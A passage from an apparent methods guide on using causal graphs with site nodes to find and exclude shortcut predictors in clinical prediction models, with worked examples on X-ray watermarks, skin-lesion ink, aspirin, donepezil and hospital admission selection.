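- **Population.** Sites differ in their patients' age, sex, ethnicity and wealth, in how common and how severe a disease is, and in who gets a referral. Hospital patients are usually sicker than those in general practice, so a model from a hospital may give the wrong risks to people at an earlier stage of the disease.
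- **Observation and treatment practice.** Sites use different instruments, software and admission rules. A more sensitive diagnostic test can move cancer patients from one stage to another without any change in their health.
- **Definitions.** The same word can come to mean something else. The criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. COVID-19 had no code of its own in the international classification of diseases until April 2020, and doctors recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

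Changes in definition are probably the easiest to overlook, because the column keeps its name. Mount Sinai's looser pneumonia labels were one example.

None of the 11 guides describes how to consult experts. Poppe and colleagues suggest only workshops, public feedback forms and a written record of whom the team asked. But the failures at Mount Sinai and the Swiss spinal injury centre show who has the relevant knowledge and what somebody should have asked them.

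| Whom to ask | Questions | What the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | What makes you order this test or start this treatment? Would a colleague at another hospital do the same? Which patients do you send elsewhere? | Treatment habits, referral, admission rules |
| Radiographers and laboratory staff | Which machine do you use for which patients? What do you add to the image? When did the machine or its software last change? | Portable scanners, side markers, image processing |
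| Data managers | What does a blank cell mean? Who assigns the diagnosis code, and when did the rule change? Which patients never reach this dataset? | Missing values, labelling, selection |

One question suits all the experts: if the same patient had gone to the other hospital on the same day, how would the record differ? Because the patient is the same, the answers will be about practice and definitions. A separate question about which patients each hospital sees brings out differences in population.

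### The site node

The team now adds these differences to the graph. The site node is a square, usually labelled S, that stands for the setting. S = 1 might be the training hospitals and S = 2 a new hospital, or they might be the same hospital before and after the pandemic. It is only a label, so nobody gives its values probabilities and no arrow points into it. An arrow from S to a variable C means that the process that produces C may differ between settings, so these two probabilities need not be equal:

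P(C | causes of C, S = 1) and P(C | causes of C, S = 2)

If there is no arrow from S to C, the team is assuming that C arises from its causes in the same way everywhere.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) shows how to place the node, using a hypothetical model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the dataset does not record, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease.

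lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S

lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin

The modeller goes through the arrows and asks which would be different at another hospital. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it in the same way everywhere, but doctors differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so S points only to aspirin. S should point to a variable only if that variable would still differ between hospitals among patients for whom all its other causes were the same. Chest pain may well be rarer at a hospital that prescribes more aspirin, but it gets no arrow from S because the arrow from aspirin to chest pain already accounts for the difference. It is easy to make the mistake of drawing an arrow from S to every variable whose average differs between hospitals.

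Papers mark differences between sites in different ways. In the aspirin paper, each site node may point to only one variable, so a graph with three differences has three squares. Butler and colleagues let one difference affect several variables. In their paper on the asthma example, Subbaswamy and colleagues instead colour the arrows that may change, which can be more precise. For example, hospitals might agree on how low blood oxygen must be for intensive care but disagree about how asthma should affect admission. A square pointing to intensive care would mark the whole admission decision as liable to vary, while a coloured arrow from asthma would mark only asthma's effect on it.

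In the watermark example, "hospital" can mean two things. In the graph COVID-19 → admitting hospital → watermark, it is an ordinary variable whose value is one of the original four hospitals. S then distinguishes the four-hospital system from the fifth hospital and points to the watermark. A team could also treat each hospital as its own setting. The hospital is then the site node S, with one arrow to COVID-19, because the rate differs between hospitals, and another to the watermark. Both graphs link the disease to the watermark, but a drawing that mixes them will have an arrow into S.

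### Unmeasured causes and missing arrows

Smoking is on the aspirin graph although it is not in the dataset. Without it, the only path from lung cancer to aspirin would run through chest pain, and researchers would have no reason to suspect that a hospital's prescribing habits could affect a cancer diagnosis. Eight of the 11 guides tell researchers to include unmeasured causes. To find them, researchers take each pair of variables on the graph and ask whether anything affects both. For X-rays, one such cause may be the hospital department. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses pneumonia from images taken in different departments, each with its own equipment and its own style of text, orientation and colouring. Nobody recorded which department took each image.

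The team can add arrows one at a time, wherever an effect seems likely, or join every pair of variables and then remove the arrows it can argue against. Most of the guides prefer the first way. The second is slower, but it ensures that every missing arrow was removed on purpose. This matters because leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than putting one in, and Poppe and colleagues recommend that researchers justify omissions first. A graph with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 45 for ten variables and 91 for fourteen. Arranging the variables from left to right in order of time settles most of the directions. Starting with every arrow also suits the site node, S. The team draws an arrow from S to every variable and removes one only when an expert can say why the process behind that variable is the same everywhere.

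Few published graphs come with such reasons. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 50 of them, the researchers gave no evidence for the arrows, so a reader could not check those graphs. Researchers reported that experts had taken part for only 11 graphs, though others may have consulted experts without saying so. Only three graphs showed a collider. Nearly all 72 graphs came from studies of treatments and risk factors, not from prediction research.

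### Four structures to look for

Once S is on the graph, there are four common ways in which a predictor can turn out to be a shortcut.

| Structure | Example | S points to |
|---|---|---|
| The target affects the predictor through the site | COVID-19 → admitting hospital → watermark | watermark |
| The target and the predictor share a cause | lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin | aspirin |
| The predictor affects the target at some sites only | asthma → intensive care → survival | intensive care |
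| Selection into the data | gout → clinic visit ← rheumatoid arthritis | clinic visit |

Experts will spot a watermark easily because it has no medical meaning. Asthma is harder because it is a real lung disease, and any doctor would expect it to matter in pneumonia. Asking what the hospital does differently for patients with asthma would have exposed the problem, but asking whether asthma is relevant would not.

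Teams most easily leave selection off the graph, because it happens before they receive the data. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) treats selection as an extra node that can open unstable paths. Only three of the 11 guides tell researchers to draw such a node, with a box around it to show that every record in the data has the same value for it. In the gout example, the box goes around the clinic visit.

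### Ink marks on photographs of skin

Butler and colleagues apply their framework to a model for detecting melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around suspicious lesions, and the ink appears in the photographs. The model's target is the biopsy result. The disease is an unmeasured cause of both that result and the lesion's appearance. The site node represents the institution or the individual doctor, because marking habits vary by institution and by doctor.

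biopsy result ← disease → appearance → image

appearance → ink → image

S → ink

Ink therefore has two causes, the lesion's appearance and the clinic's marking habits. The arrow from appearance makes ink a real clue to melanoma, even within a single clinic, but the arrow from S makes it unreliable elsewhere. For example, ink suggests melanoma at a clinic where doctors circle only the lesions they strongly suspect, but not at one where they circle everything they photograph.

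Butler and colleagues call the path from S through ink to the image the unstable one. That path alone does not reach the diagnosis, so it could not produce a shortcut without a link between ink and disease. The lesion's appearance supplies one link. Butler and colleagues mention another, a possible association between the site and the biopsy result that comes from differences in referral or biopsy practice. The team should ask a dermatologist which of these practices differs, because they belong in different places on the graph. If one clinic receives more suspicious referrals, its patients have more melanoma, and S needs an arrow to the disease. If clinics differ in which lesions they biopsy, the difference lies in selection, since a lesion without a biopsy has no recorded target and drops out of the data:

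appearance → biopsy taken ← S

Both can be true at once.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research in which a network that separated moles from melanomas mistook several benign moles with ink beside them for melanomas. Its specificity (the share of benign lesions it classified correctly) fell significantly as a result. The paper's own study still included marked images. Its researchers wanted to tell invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of the skin, and they thought ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion in their data needed surgery. They acknowledged, however, that doctors might outline the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. Changing the target therefore changes the question for the dermatologist, which here is whether doctors mark thick melanomas more than thin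 ones, rather than melanomas more than moles.

At the feasibility stage, the team asks whether the lesion's appearance is informative enough without the ink. Butler and colleagues are optimistic, because public collections already contain images from several sites with different kinds of marks. A team can use these images either to remove the ink before training or to train a model that ignores it.

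### When the graph is incomplete or the experts disagree

A causal graph will miss any difference between sites that nobody mentions. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs look different there and reweight the data, which hardly helps. They later learn that the two hospitals use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient, and that the investigators should have calibrated the measurements. A nurse at either hospital could have named the monitors, but the investigators could not tell from the data alone whether the patients or the equipment had changed. Butler and colleagues concede that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and add that some influences, such as professional norms or the way staff organise their work, may be hard to draw at all.

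Experts may also disagree, and data often cannot settle the matter. In *An Application of the Causal Roadmap in Two Safety Monitoring Case Studies*, Williamson, Wyss and colleagues (2023) note that the assumptions in a graph of painkillers and kidney injury cannot be proven empirically and that investigators may dispute them. The graph is meant to state those assumptions openly. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) also argues for stating assumptions openly in imaging, and warns that identifying them is the hard part.

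A team does not need agreement on every arrow. It can keep one graph for each opinion, work out which predictors each graph would exclude, and compare the lists. If the lists match, the team can leave the disagreement unresolved. If they differ, the team knows which arrow to discuss again or check against data from a second site. *Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction* gives a small example, although its competing graphs came from an algorithm, not from experts. The algorithm could not determine how two pairs of variables were related. One pair allowed three possibilities and the other two, so there were six possible graphs. Only the pair that included survival affected which predictors the researchers would keep, so they could leave the other pair unresolved.

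Images raise a different difficulty, because the graph has nodes such as "ink" and "appearance" while the model receives only pixels. People can point to ink in an image, but Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to define a scanner's signature. A team can still draw scanner → image processing → image, with an arrow from S to the scanner, to record that a shortcut probably exists. However, the graph doesn't show which pixels to delete, and the team can't assume that a neural network will sort the pixels into the right nodes by itself. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 82 studies of methods that try to carry causal knowledge from one setting to another, and concluded that it is still largely unverified whether these networks learn real causes or only correlations that happen to be stable.

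### Language models as drafters

Since experts' time is scarce, researchers have tried having language models draft the graph. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 for causal graphs of statins and cardiovascular disease, a heavily studied subject. They checked 15 drafts against the seven risk factors in a standard risk score. Seven drafts contained six of the factors, and none contained all seven because they all left out race. One draft had a two-way arrow between statins and cholesterol, which a causal graph does not allow. In the three runs where the prompt included an example graph, GPT-4o cited 31 sources, six of which did not exist. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

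Experts can find it harder to judge whether an arrow exists than which way it points. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, treat these as separate questions. They cite earlier research in which language models did well on direction but could struggle with existence, because they confused correlation with causation. Human experts are prone to the same mistake. Existence is also hard to judge because a direct arrow from A to B depends on what else is on the graph. If A affects B only through C, the direct arrow should be removed once C is added. Tench and Demeester therefore rely mainly on algorithms that analyse data to find the arrows, and on the expert, human or machine, to decide their direction. This weakness is a problem for a team that has to justify every missing arrow, because the team needs to know which arrows exist.

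Language models also seem to draw too many arrows. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared a model's graphs of 46 mental health sessions with graphs by two human annotators. The graphs were similar in size, but the model drew an average of 29% of the possible arrows, compared with 25% for the humans. The model's graphs also had more triangles (three variables all joined to one another), with 1.06 per graph against 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators. The model had evaluated every pair of variables in turn, and experts generally found the extra arrows plausible. An unnecessary arrow is usually a smaller error than a missing one, although an unnecessary arrow from S could lead to a good predictor being excluded.

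Splitting the work into steps may help. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) reports that researchers had shown single prompts to be accurate only for graphs of up to five variables in well-understood settings. Its pipeline used GPT-5-mini in five steps, starting with the clinical reasoning, and produced graphs averaging 14 variables and 21 arrows. A graph of that size leaves out 70 of its 91 possible arrows, which is a lot for an expert to check. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) used a second language model to criticise the first one's arrows. The second model listed several common causes that were not in the dataset, which is useful to a team looking for unmeasured causes.

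These studies tested arrows between ordinary variables, not arrows from a site node. A language model's training data may include published research showing that hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin. It is much less likely to include which scanners one hospital's wards and emergency department use, so somebody who works there would probably have to supply that information.

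## Deciding from the graph which predictors to exclude

The predictors kept in the model should, taken together, block every path in the graph between the site node S and the target. Simply deleting every predictor that S points to would be a mistake, because some of those predictors are necessary for correct predictions at a new site, and some predictors that S does not point to are unsafe.

### Stable sets

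The rule comes from research on a neighbouring problem. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, wanted to know when the effect of a treatment measured in one city would also hold in another. They call a set of variables S-admissible if the outcome no longer depends on the site node once those variables are known. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) notes that Pearl and Bareinboim had already considered classifiers as well, and that the condition is easy to check on a graph. In their aspirin paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues use it to choose predictors. For a set of predictors X, it reads

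P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X, S = 2)

A set of predictors X is stable if patients with the same values of X have the same risk of the outcome Y, whichever site S they attend. On the graph, X is stable if it closes every path between S and Y. Including a variable on a path closes that path, unless the variable is a collider, which can open it. If a path stays open, the risk might still be the same at every site by coincidence, but there is no reason to expect this.

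The condition does not require the predictors to be equally common at both sites. Suppose the sites differ only in their patients' ages:

S → age → Y

The disease affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones at both sites. Older patients make up 20% of the first site and 60% of the second, so the overall rates are 14% and 22%. A model trained at the first site without age predicts a 14% risk for everyone at the second, which is too low on average. A model with age predicts the right risk for each age group at both sites. Age therefore has to stay in the model, even though S points to it.

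A mark on the image is different if the disease affects who gets one and the sites have different marking habits:

S → mark ← Y

The mark is a collider, so the path is closed unless the model uses the mark as a predictor. The mark therefore has to be excluded.

Pearl and Bareinboim have an example in which two similar variables need opposite treatment. Researchers want to apply results from Los Angeles to New York, and age affects the outcome. If they have recorded age, they can use it even if New Yorkers are older. Now suppose they have recorded only language proficiency, which reflects age but has no effect on the outcome. If the cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the graph is

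S → proficiency ← age → Y

If New Yorkers tend to be younger than people in Los Angeles with the same proficiency, predictions based on proficiency go wrong, and leaving proficiency out solves the problem. But if New Yorkers are older on average, leaving it out does not help, and researchers have to record age. Both situations produce a difference in average proficiency, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the proficiency scores and have to know how the difference arose.

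Predictors can't be approved or rejected one at a time, because the stability of each also depends on which others are included. If age differs between sites and the disease causes lung opacity, the graph is S → age → Y → opacity. Opacity alone is not a stable set, because the path from S through age to the disease is open. A patient with opacity is more likely to have the disease at the site with older patients. Adding age blocks that path, so age and opacity together are stable.

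### A step-by-step search

A team can search for a stable set as follows:

1. Look for an arrow from S to Y. If there is one, no set of predictors is stable, and the team needs the method for differing disease rates described below.
2. Note any variable that decided who entered the data, such as admission to hospital. The analyst has already conditioned on it, so it counts as part of every set.
3. Start with all the available predictors that are causes of Y or of entry into the data, whether directly or through other variables. Trace every path from S to Y. If one is open, no other choice from the same list of predictors will close them all, and the team has to record another variable or use a different method.
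4. Add the other predictors one at a time and trace the paths again. Set aside any predictor that opens a path, but try it again later, because another addition may close that path.
5. Compare the stable sets on training-site patients whom the model has not seen, and keep the set that predicts best.

The third step saves work because, in any causal graph, if some set of the available predictors closes every path, this starting set does too. When the list is short, software can also check every combination, such as the 1,024 possible sets from ten candidates.

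The aspirin example shows why the order matters. In its graph, smoking leads to lung cancer and aspirin use, which both affect chest pain, and S points only to aspirin use.

| Predictors in the model | Open path from S to lung cancer | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes |
| Aspirin | S → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer | No |
| Chest pain | The same path, and S → aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer | No |
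| Aspirin and chest pain | S → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer | No |
| Smoking and chest pain | S → aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer | No |
| Smoking, aspirin and chest pain | None | Yes |

Subbaswamy and colleagues assume that nobody recorded smoking, which rules out the last two rows. That leaves the empty set as the only stable one, so a team that only selects predictors can do no better than give every patient the average risk. Chest pain is unsafe as an ordinary predictor, even though S does not point to it, because aspirin affects it and it therefore carries information about prescribing. Their method, the surgery estimator, changes the calculation instead of excluding predictors, and can still use both aspirin and chest pain.

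If the hospital starts to record smoking, all three predictors become usable. Aspirin then has to stay in the model, even though it is the only variable that S points to, because removing it would make the stable set unstable. Without aspirin, the model would treat a lack of chest pain as equally strong evidence against cancer at every hospital, although at some hospitals more patients have no pain because they take aspirin.

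### The watermark in numbers

An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of excluding a mark. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients. The disease rate is 40% at A and 5% at B, and only A stamps a mark on its X-rays. At every hospital, opacity appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.

At hospital A, 320 sick and 60 healthy patients have opacity. At hospital B, 40 sick and 95 healthy patients do. A model that uses both the mark and opacity assigns a risk of 84% (320/380) to marked images with opacity and 30% (40/135) to unmarked images with opacity. A model that uses only opacity pools the hospitals and assigns 70% (360/515) to both. Without opacity, the risk is low in every case.

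Suppose the hospitals flag every patient whose predicted risk is above 50%. The first model flags images that have both the mark and opacity, and the second flags all images with opacity.

| Where the models are used | Accuracy with the mark | Accuracy without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A and B | 90.5% | 87.75% |
| New hospital, no marks, 20% have the disease | 80% | 88% |
| New hospital, no marks, 5% have the disease | 95% | 89.5% |

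In training, the mark helps only at hospital B. There the first model flags nobody and is right about the 950 healthy patients, while the second flags 40 sick patients but also 95 healthy ones. At both new hospitals the mark is absent, so the first model treats everyone as a patient of hospital B and flags nobody. It does poorly at the hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, and well at the last one because that hospital happens to have B's disease rate.

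If the disease rate is r, flagging nobody is correct for a fraction 1 − r of patients, and flagging everyone with opacity is correct for 0.8r + 0.9(1 − r). The two are equally accurate when r is one ninth, or about 11%. Excluding the mark improves accuracy at unmarked hospitals where the disease rate is above that threshold and reduces it where the rate is below.

Accuracy gives a missed patient and a false alarm equal weight, which few doctors would accept. At the hospital with a 5% rate, the more accurate model misses every sick patient, while the other finds four out of five.

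In training, the AUC is 0.92 for the model with the mark and 0.85 for the model without it. At any hospital without the mark, both models score exactly 0.85, because both rank patients with opacity above those without. The AUC would not show which model to choose, because it does not measure calibration, which the mark has damaged in the first model.

### When the disease rate itself differs

Strictly speaking, opacity is not a stable set in this example. The hospitals have different disease rates, so there is an arrow from S to Y:

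S → Y → opacity

No predictor can block a path that consists of a single arrow, so the risk for a patient with opacity still differs by hospital. It is 84% at A, 30% at B and 67% at the new hospital, where 20% of patients have the disease. Applied literally, the rule would reject opacity and every other sign of disease, as well as the mark.

A weaker condition can still hold. Butler and colleagues describe "label shift", in which P(Y) changes between sites while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, the disease is more common at one hospital but looks the same in patients who have it. Opacity meets this condition because it appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every site. The mark does not, because sick patients get one at A but not at B.

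If P(X | Y) is the same everywhere, a team can correct the model for a new disease rate without retraining it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the correction is

new odds for a patient = model's odds × (odds of disease at the new site ÷ odds of disease in training)

The disease rate in training was 22.5%, or odds of 0.29. The model without the mark gives a patient with opacity a 70% risk, or odds of 2.32. At the hospital with a 5% disease rate (odds of 0.053), the patient's odds fall to 0.42, a risk of 30%. At the hospital with a 20% rate, they fall only to 2, a risk of 67%. Corrected for the local rate, the model flags nobody at the first hospital and everyone with opacity at the second, so its accuracy is 95% and 88%. It matches the better model at each hospital without using the mark.

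The team needs the new site's disease rate, r, but may not need diagnoses to estimate it. In this example, the share of X-rays showing opacity is 0.1 + 0.7r, so if 24% of the new hospital's X-rays show opacity, r must be 20%. The calculation also assumes that P(X | Y) is the same at the new hospital, and it would be wrong if that hospital's scanner made healthy lungs look paler.

To check the condition on the graph, the team conditions on Y and looks for open paths between S and the predictors. The method works for effects of the disease, such as opacity, but generally fails for causes. In S → Y ← age, the disease is a collider, so conditioning on it links age to the site. Butler and colleagues point out that a model can use effects as predictors in diagnosis, where the disease is already present, but not in prognosis, where the outcome has yet to happen. Even in diagnosis, an effect can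 fail the condition if one hospital receives more severe cases, since severe disease may produce more opacity.

An arrow from S to Y sometimes means only that the graph lacks detail. If age explains why disease rates differ, the team can replace the arrow with S → age → Y and use age as a predictor, which makes strict stability possible again. An arrow from S to Y should remain only for the part of the difference that the recorded causes do not explain.

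### Shortcut predictors and selection diagrams

Avoiding shortcuts and choosing a stable set of predictors require the same knowledge of what differs between sites, and they give the same answer for the original watermark. Ploddi and colleagues write in their review that the shortcut predictor "is essentially the same idea as the selection diagram", but a selection diagram is a drawing and a shortcut is a kind of predictor, so comparing the two methods is more useful. Bellamy and colleagues state, without proof, that shortcuts as they define them would violate earlier conditions for carrying a prediction from one setting to another.

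The closest formal link is a theorem in the paper on asthma and pneumonia by Subbaswamy and colleagues. Under this theorem, P(Y | X) is stable if no open path from X to Y contains an arrow that varies between sites and the process that produces Y is the same at every site. The first condition resembles the definition by Bellamy and colleagues, which does not include the second. If only the disease rate differs between sites, opacity is a non-shortcut predictor under that definition, because the path from disease to opacity is conserved, but it is not a stable set.

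The approach of Bellamy and colleagues can also exclude predictors that the approach of Subbaswamy and colleagues would keep. Bellamy and colleagues call a predictor a shortcut if it has even one bad path, whatever else is in the model, but another predictor may close that path. In the pneumonia example, asthma is a shortcut because hospitals differ in whether they send patients with asthma to intensive care. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a model with both asthma and intensive care as predictors would be stable. A triage model can't use both, because triage happens before anyone enters intensive care, but a model that doctors use later could. Likewise, where lung opacity alone decides which hospital takes the patient, a model that already includes opacity can add the watermark and remain stable.

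Looking for individual shortcuts is related to assessing the whole set of predictors, but treating them as the same task can lead a team to drop good predictors or to trust a set that needs recalibration. Looking for shortcuts is a good way to start a conversation with experts, since they can discuss one predictor at a time, but the decision to exclude should rest on the whole set.

The review's own example shows how much depends on the rest of the graph. Ploddi and colleagues predict cardiovascular disease from smoking and statin use, both of which differ between populations, and describe the pair as S-admissible as long as no other cause of the disease differs. That condition is not quite enough. Doctors prescribe statins for high cholesterol, which also causes cardiovascular disease. If nobody has recorded cholesterol, the graph contains

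S → statins ← cholesterol → cardiovascular disease

and using statins opens the path, even if cholesterol levels are the same in both populations. Statins are safe only if the model also has the reasons for prescribing them that affect the disease.

### Donepezil in dementia prognosis

Butler and colleagues apply their framework to a model that predicts whether a patient's dementia will be severe in two years. The candidate predictors are a prescription for donepezil, which treats the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and p-tau217, a protein that indicates Alzheimer's changes in the brain. Neurodegeneration, the loss of brain cells, is an unmeasured cause of both predictors and the target.

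severe dementia ← neurodegeneration → p-tau217

S → donepezil ← neurodegeneration

Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced. A model trained there learns to associate a prescription with the approach of severe dementia. At a clinic that prescribes at the first signs, the same model greatly overestimates the risk for many patients.

Donepezil is a collider on the only path from S to the target. Leaving it out keeps the path closed, so p-tau217 alone is a stable set. Including it opens the path, and p-tau217 cannot close it again because it measures neurodegeneration imperfectly. Butler and colleagues therefore exclude donepezil, but add that a team could keep it if a stress test showed that the loss at other clinics was small, or if data from the new clinic let the team adjust for its prescribing policy.

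This solution assumes that donepezil does not affect how severe the dementia is in two years. If the drug delayed severe symptoms, there would be a second path, S → donepezil → severe dementia. Including the prescription in the model would close this path but open the other one, so neither including it nor leaving it out would be stable. The team should therefore ask a neurologist both who receives the drug and how much it changes the target.

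### Asthma in heart-failure admissions

In another example by Butler and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return to hospital. One candidate predictor is severe asthma, which is assumed to be unrelated to heart failure in the general population. Both conditions make admission more likely, and the training hospital has a stricter admission policy than the community hospital where doctors will use the model.

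asthma → admission ← severity of heart failure → readmission

S → admission

Every record comes from an admitted patient, so the data are already conditioned on admission, the collider. At the strict hospital, patients without asthma had to have worse heart failure than those with asthma to be admitted, so the model learns that asthma protects against readmission. Butler and colleagues conclude that the model should preferably not use asthma as a predictor.

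Excluding asthma is not enough to satisfy the rule for stable sets. Every patient in the data was admitted, and admission is a collider, so the path S → admission ← severity → readmission is open whether or not the model uses asthma. Suppose 30% of all patients have severe heart failure and 20% have asthma. The strict hospital admits everyone with severe heart failure, and admits milder cases only if they also have asthma. The community hospital admits everyone.

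| Patients admitted | Severe heart failure, strict hospital | Severe heart failure, community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 30% | 30% |
| Without asthma | 100% | 30% |
| All | 68% | 30% |

A model that uses asthma as a predictor is badly wrong about community patients without asthma. But a model that ignores asthma is still trained on data from a hospital where 68% of patients are severe cases, so it overestimates the risk of community patients in general. Dropping asthma therefore removes a misleading predictor but doesn't make the predictions stable. It is better to measure the severity of the heart failure and use it as a predictor, because this closes the path and asthma then adds no further information.

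Butler and colleagues propose weighting each patient in the training data by the inverse of their chance of admission, so the kinds of patient the hospital rarely admits count for more. This requires data on people the hospital turned away, and it is impossible in the extreme example above, where milder patients without asthma have no chance of admission. The weights also make the training data represent the general population, so if the community hospital selects its patients too, even mildly, a model without severity will still not fit them exactly.

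### Causes, effects and the Markov blanket

Tracing paths is laborious, and some researchers prefer the simpler rule of predicting from causes of the target. Piccininni and colleagues give the theoretical argument using the APOE ε4 gene variant, a cause of Alzheimer's disease, and tau protein, an effect of it. If the variant is more common in a new population, the probability of disease among carriers need not change, because the process by which the variant leads to disease is separate from whatever made the variant common. But the probability of disease given high tau, like the probability given opacity in the hospital example, depends on how common the disease is. It will therefore probably change if high tau is more or less common in the new population.

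In a graph with a site node S, the direct causes of the outcome Y form a stable set of predictors if the team has measured all of them and no arrow runs from S to Y. This justifies using only direct causes as predictors, but both conditions are hard to meet. A model that detects disease from X-rays also has few causes of the disease among its inputs.

The second part of the paper concerns a different set, the Markov blanket, which consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has the blanket, no other variable on the graph adds information about the target. Piccininni and colleagues tested the blanket on 100,000 simulated datasets. Each had its own random causal graph, 10,000 records and 25 variables, one of which was the target. They compared eight prediction methods by the average gap between predicted and observed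 risk, where smaller is better. The results below are for the 62,159 datasets in which they could calculate the gap for every method.

| Method | Average gap | Datasets where the Markov blanket was as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Markov blanket | 0.0196 | |
| Logistic regression, all 24 predictors | 0.0198 | 57% |
| Logistic regression, direct causes only | 0.0221 | 92% |
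| Lasso, a regression that can drop weak predictors | 0.0200 | 73% |
| Ridge, a regression that shrinks coefficients but drops none | 0.0389 | 90% |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 0.0405 | 97% |

The blanket contained about four variables on average, so using it meant collecting about a sixth as many variables as using all 24 predictors. Its calibration was also better on average, but only by a tiny margin, and using every predictor was better in 43% of datasets. The simulations also favoured regression, because all the simulated relationships were of the kind that regression assumes. The poor result for direct causes is more informative, because it shows that leaving out the effects of the target loses useful information within one population.

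Piccininni and colleagues tested every model on the population it came from, so the simulations don't show how the models would perform at new sites. A Markov blanket identifies the predictors that are informative in the training data, and these can include a shortcut. In S → mark ← Y, for example, the mark belongs to the blanket of the target Y because it is a direct effect of Y.

A quick test is to add the site node, S, to the graph and check where it points. If S points to the target or to one of its direct effects, S is part of the blanket, and the other members are not a stable set. Otherwise, the blanket is stable, provided the team has measured all of it. In the aspirin example, the blanket is stable when smoking is recorded. It consists of smoking, aspirin and chest pain, and S points to aspirin, which is not an effect of lung cancer.

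Piccininni and colleagues use two diagnostic examples in their argument about causes, and their simulations support a set of predictors that includes effects of the target. Ploddi and colleagues, however, report that Piccininni and colleagues would choose predictors only from the target's causes, and that the approach is not useful for diagnosis.

### Simulating a new site before choosing

Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, describe how a team can use a causal graph to test a model's transportability without data from the new site. The team draws the graph, estimates the strength of each arrow from real data, uses those estimates to generate artificial patients, and then changes part of the graph to imitate another population.

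Their data came from 1,737 participants in a North American study of Alzheimer's disease. They drew a first graph from published research, checked it against the data and added 13 arrows where it fitted badly. They then simulated four new settings. Two lowered the mean age from about 73, one to 65 and the other to 35. A third lowered the share of people with APOE ε4 from 47% to 5%, and the fourth changed the process that determined tau levels. The models predicted cognitive impairment from its direct causes, its direct effects or all 16 variables. Tau was an effect in the earlier example, where the target was the underlying disease, but it counts as a cause here because the target is the impairment.

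In the setting with a mean age of 35, the calibration gap of a logistic regression grew by 0.300 when it used effects as predictors, 0.031 when it used all variables and 0.009 when it used causes. When only APOE ε4 changed, the difference between causes and effects was much smaller, at 0.008. When the tau process changed, the model that used causes did not get worse, and the model that used all variables got worse by 0.014.

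However, the AUC of models that used effects rose by about 0.03 in two of the new settings, and models with all variables had a higher AUC than those with causes alone in every setting. A team that only needs to rank patients might therefore prefer to use all the variables. Fehr and colleagues suggest investigating whether recalibration could correct such a model's predicted risks without harming its ranking.

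The small losses with all variables are more likely due to a slightly wrong fitted equation than to an open path. The equation's error would have grown outside the range of the training data, since the study had enrolled only people aged 55 to 90. An open path probably isn't the cause because the set includes each variable that the researchers changed, along with its causes, so it should be stable according to the graph. Random forests lost calibration even when they used only causes. A stable set guarantees that the true relationship is the same at both sites, but the model still has to learn it accurately.

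The simulation also assumes that the graph is correct. Its artificial patients follow the graph exactly, so any arrow the team forgot will be missing from the simulated site as well. Some of the estimates were implausible. In the fitted equations, for example, growing older slightly reduced the risk of cognitive impairment. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to the study's narrow age range, and note that lowering the mean age to 35 consequently reduced the rate of impairment by only about two percentage points.

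## Removing columns, marks and treatment variables

Shortcuts are easiest to remove from the data when someone can point to them, as with a hospital column, a watermark or a prescription. Even then, the same information may remain in another column or in the edited part of an image. Deletion can also discard useful information, because many unreliable predictors also have a reliable link to the target, which some methods can keep.

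### Columns and their stand-ins

Deleting a hospital column does little to stop a model from using the hospital as a predictor if other columns identify it. Common examples are a ward code that only one hospital uses, a local name for a blood test, and a pattern of blank cells like the one at the Swiss spinal injury centre.

Take hospitals A and B from the watermark example, with 1,000 patients each and disease rates of 40% and 5%. By the earlier formula, the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.75. Suppose the team deletes the hospital column but keeps a column for lactate, a blood test. Doctors order it for 90% of patients at A and 10% at B, whether or not the patient has the disease. Then

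P(disease | lactate recorded) = 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%

P(disease | lactate blank) = 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

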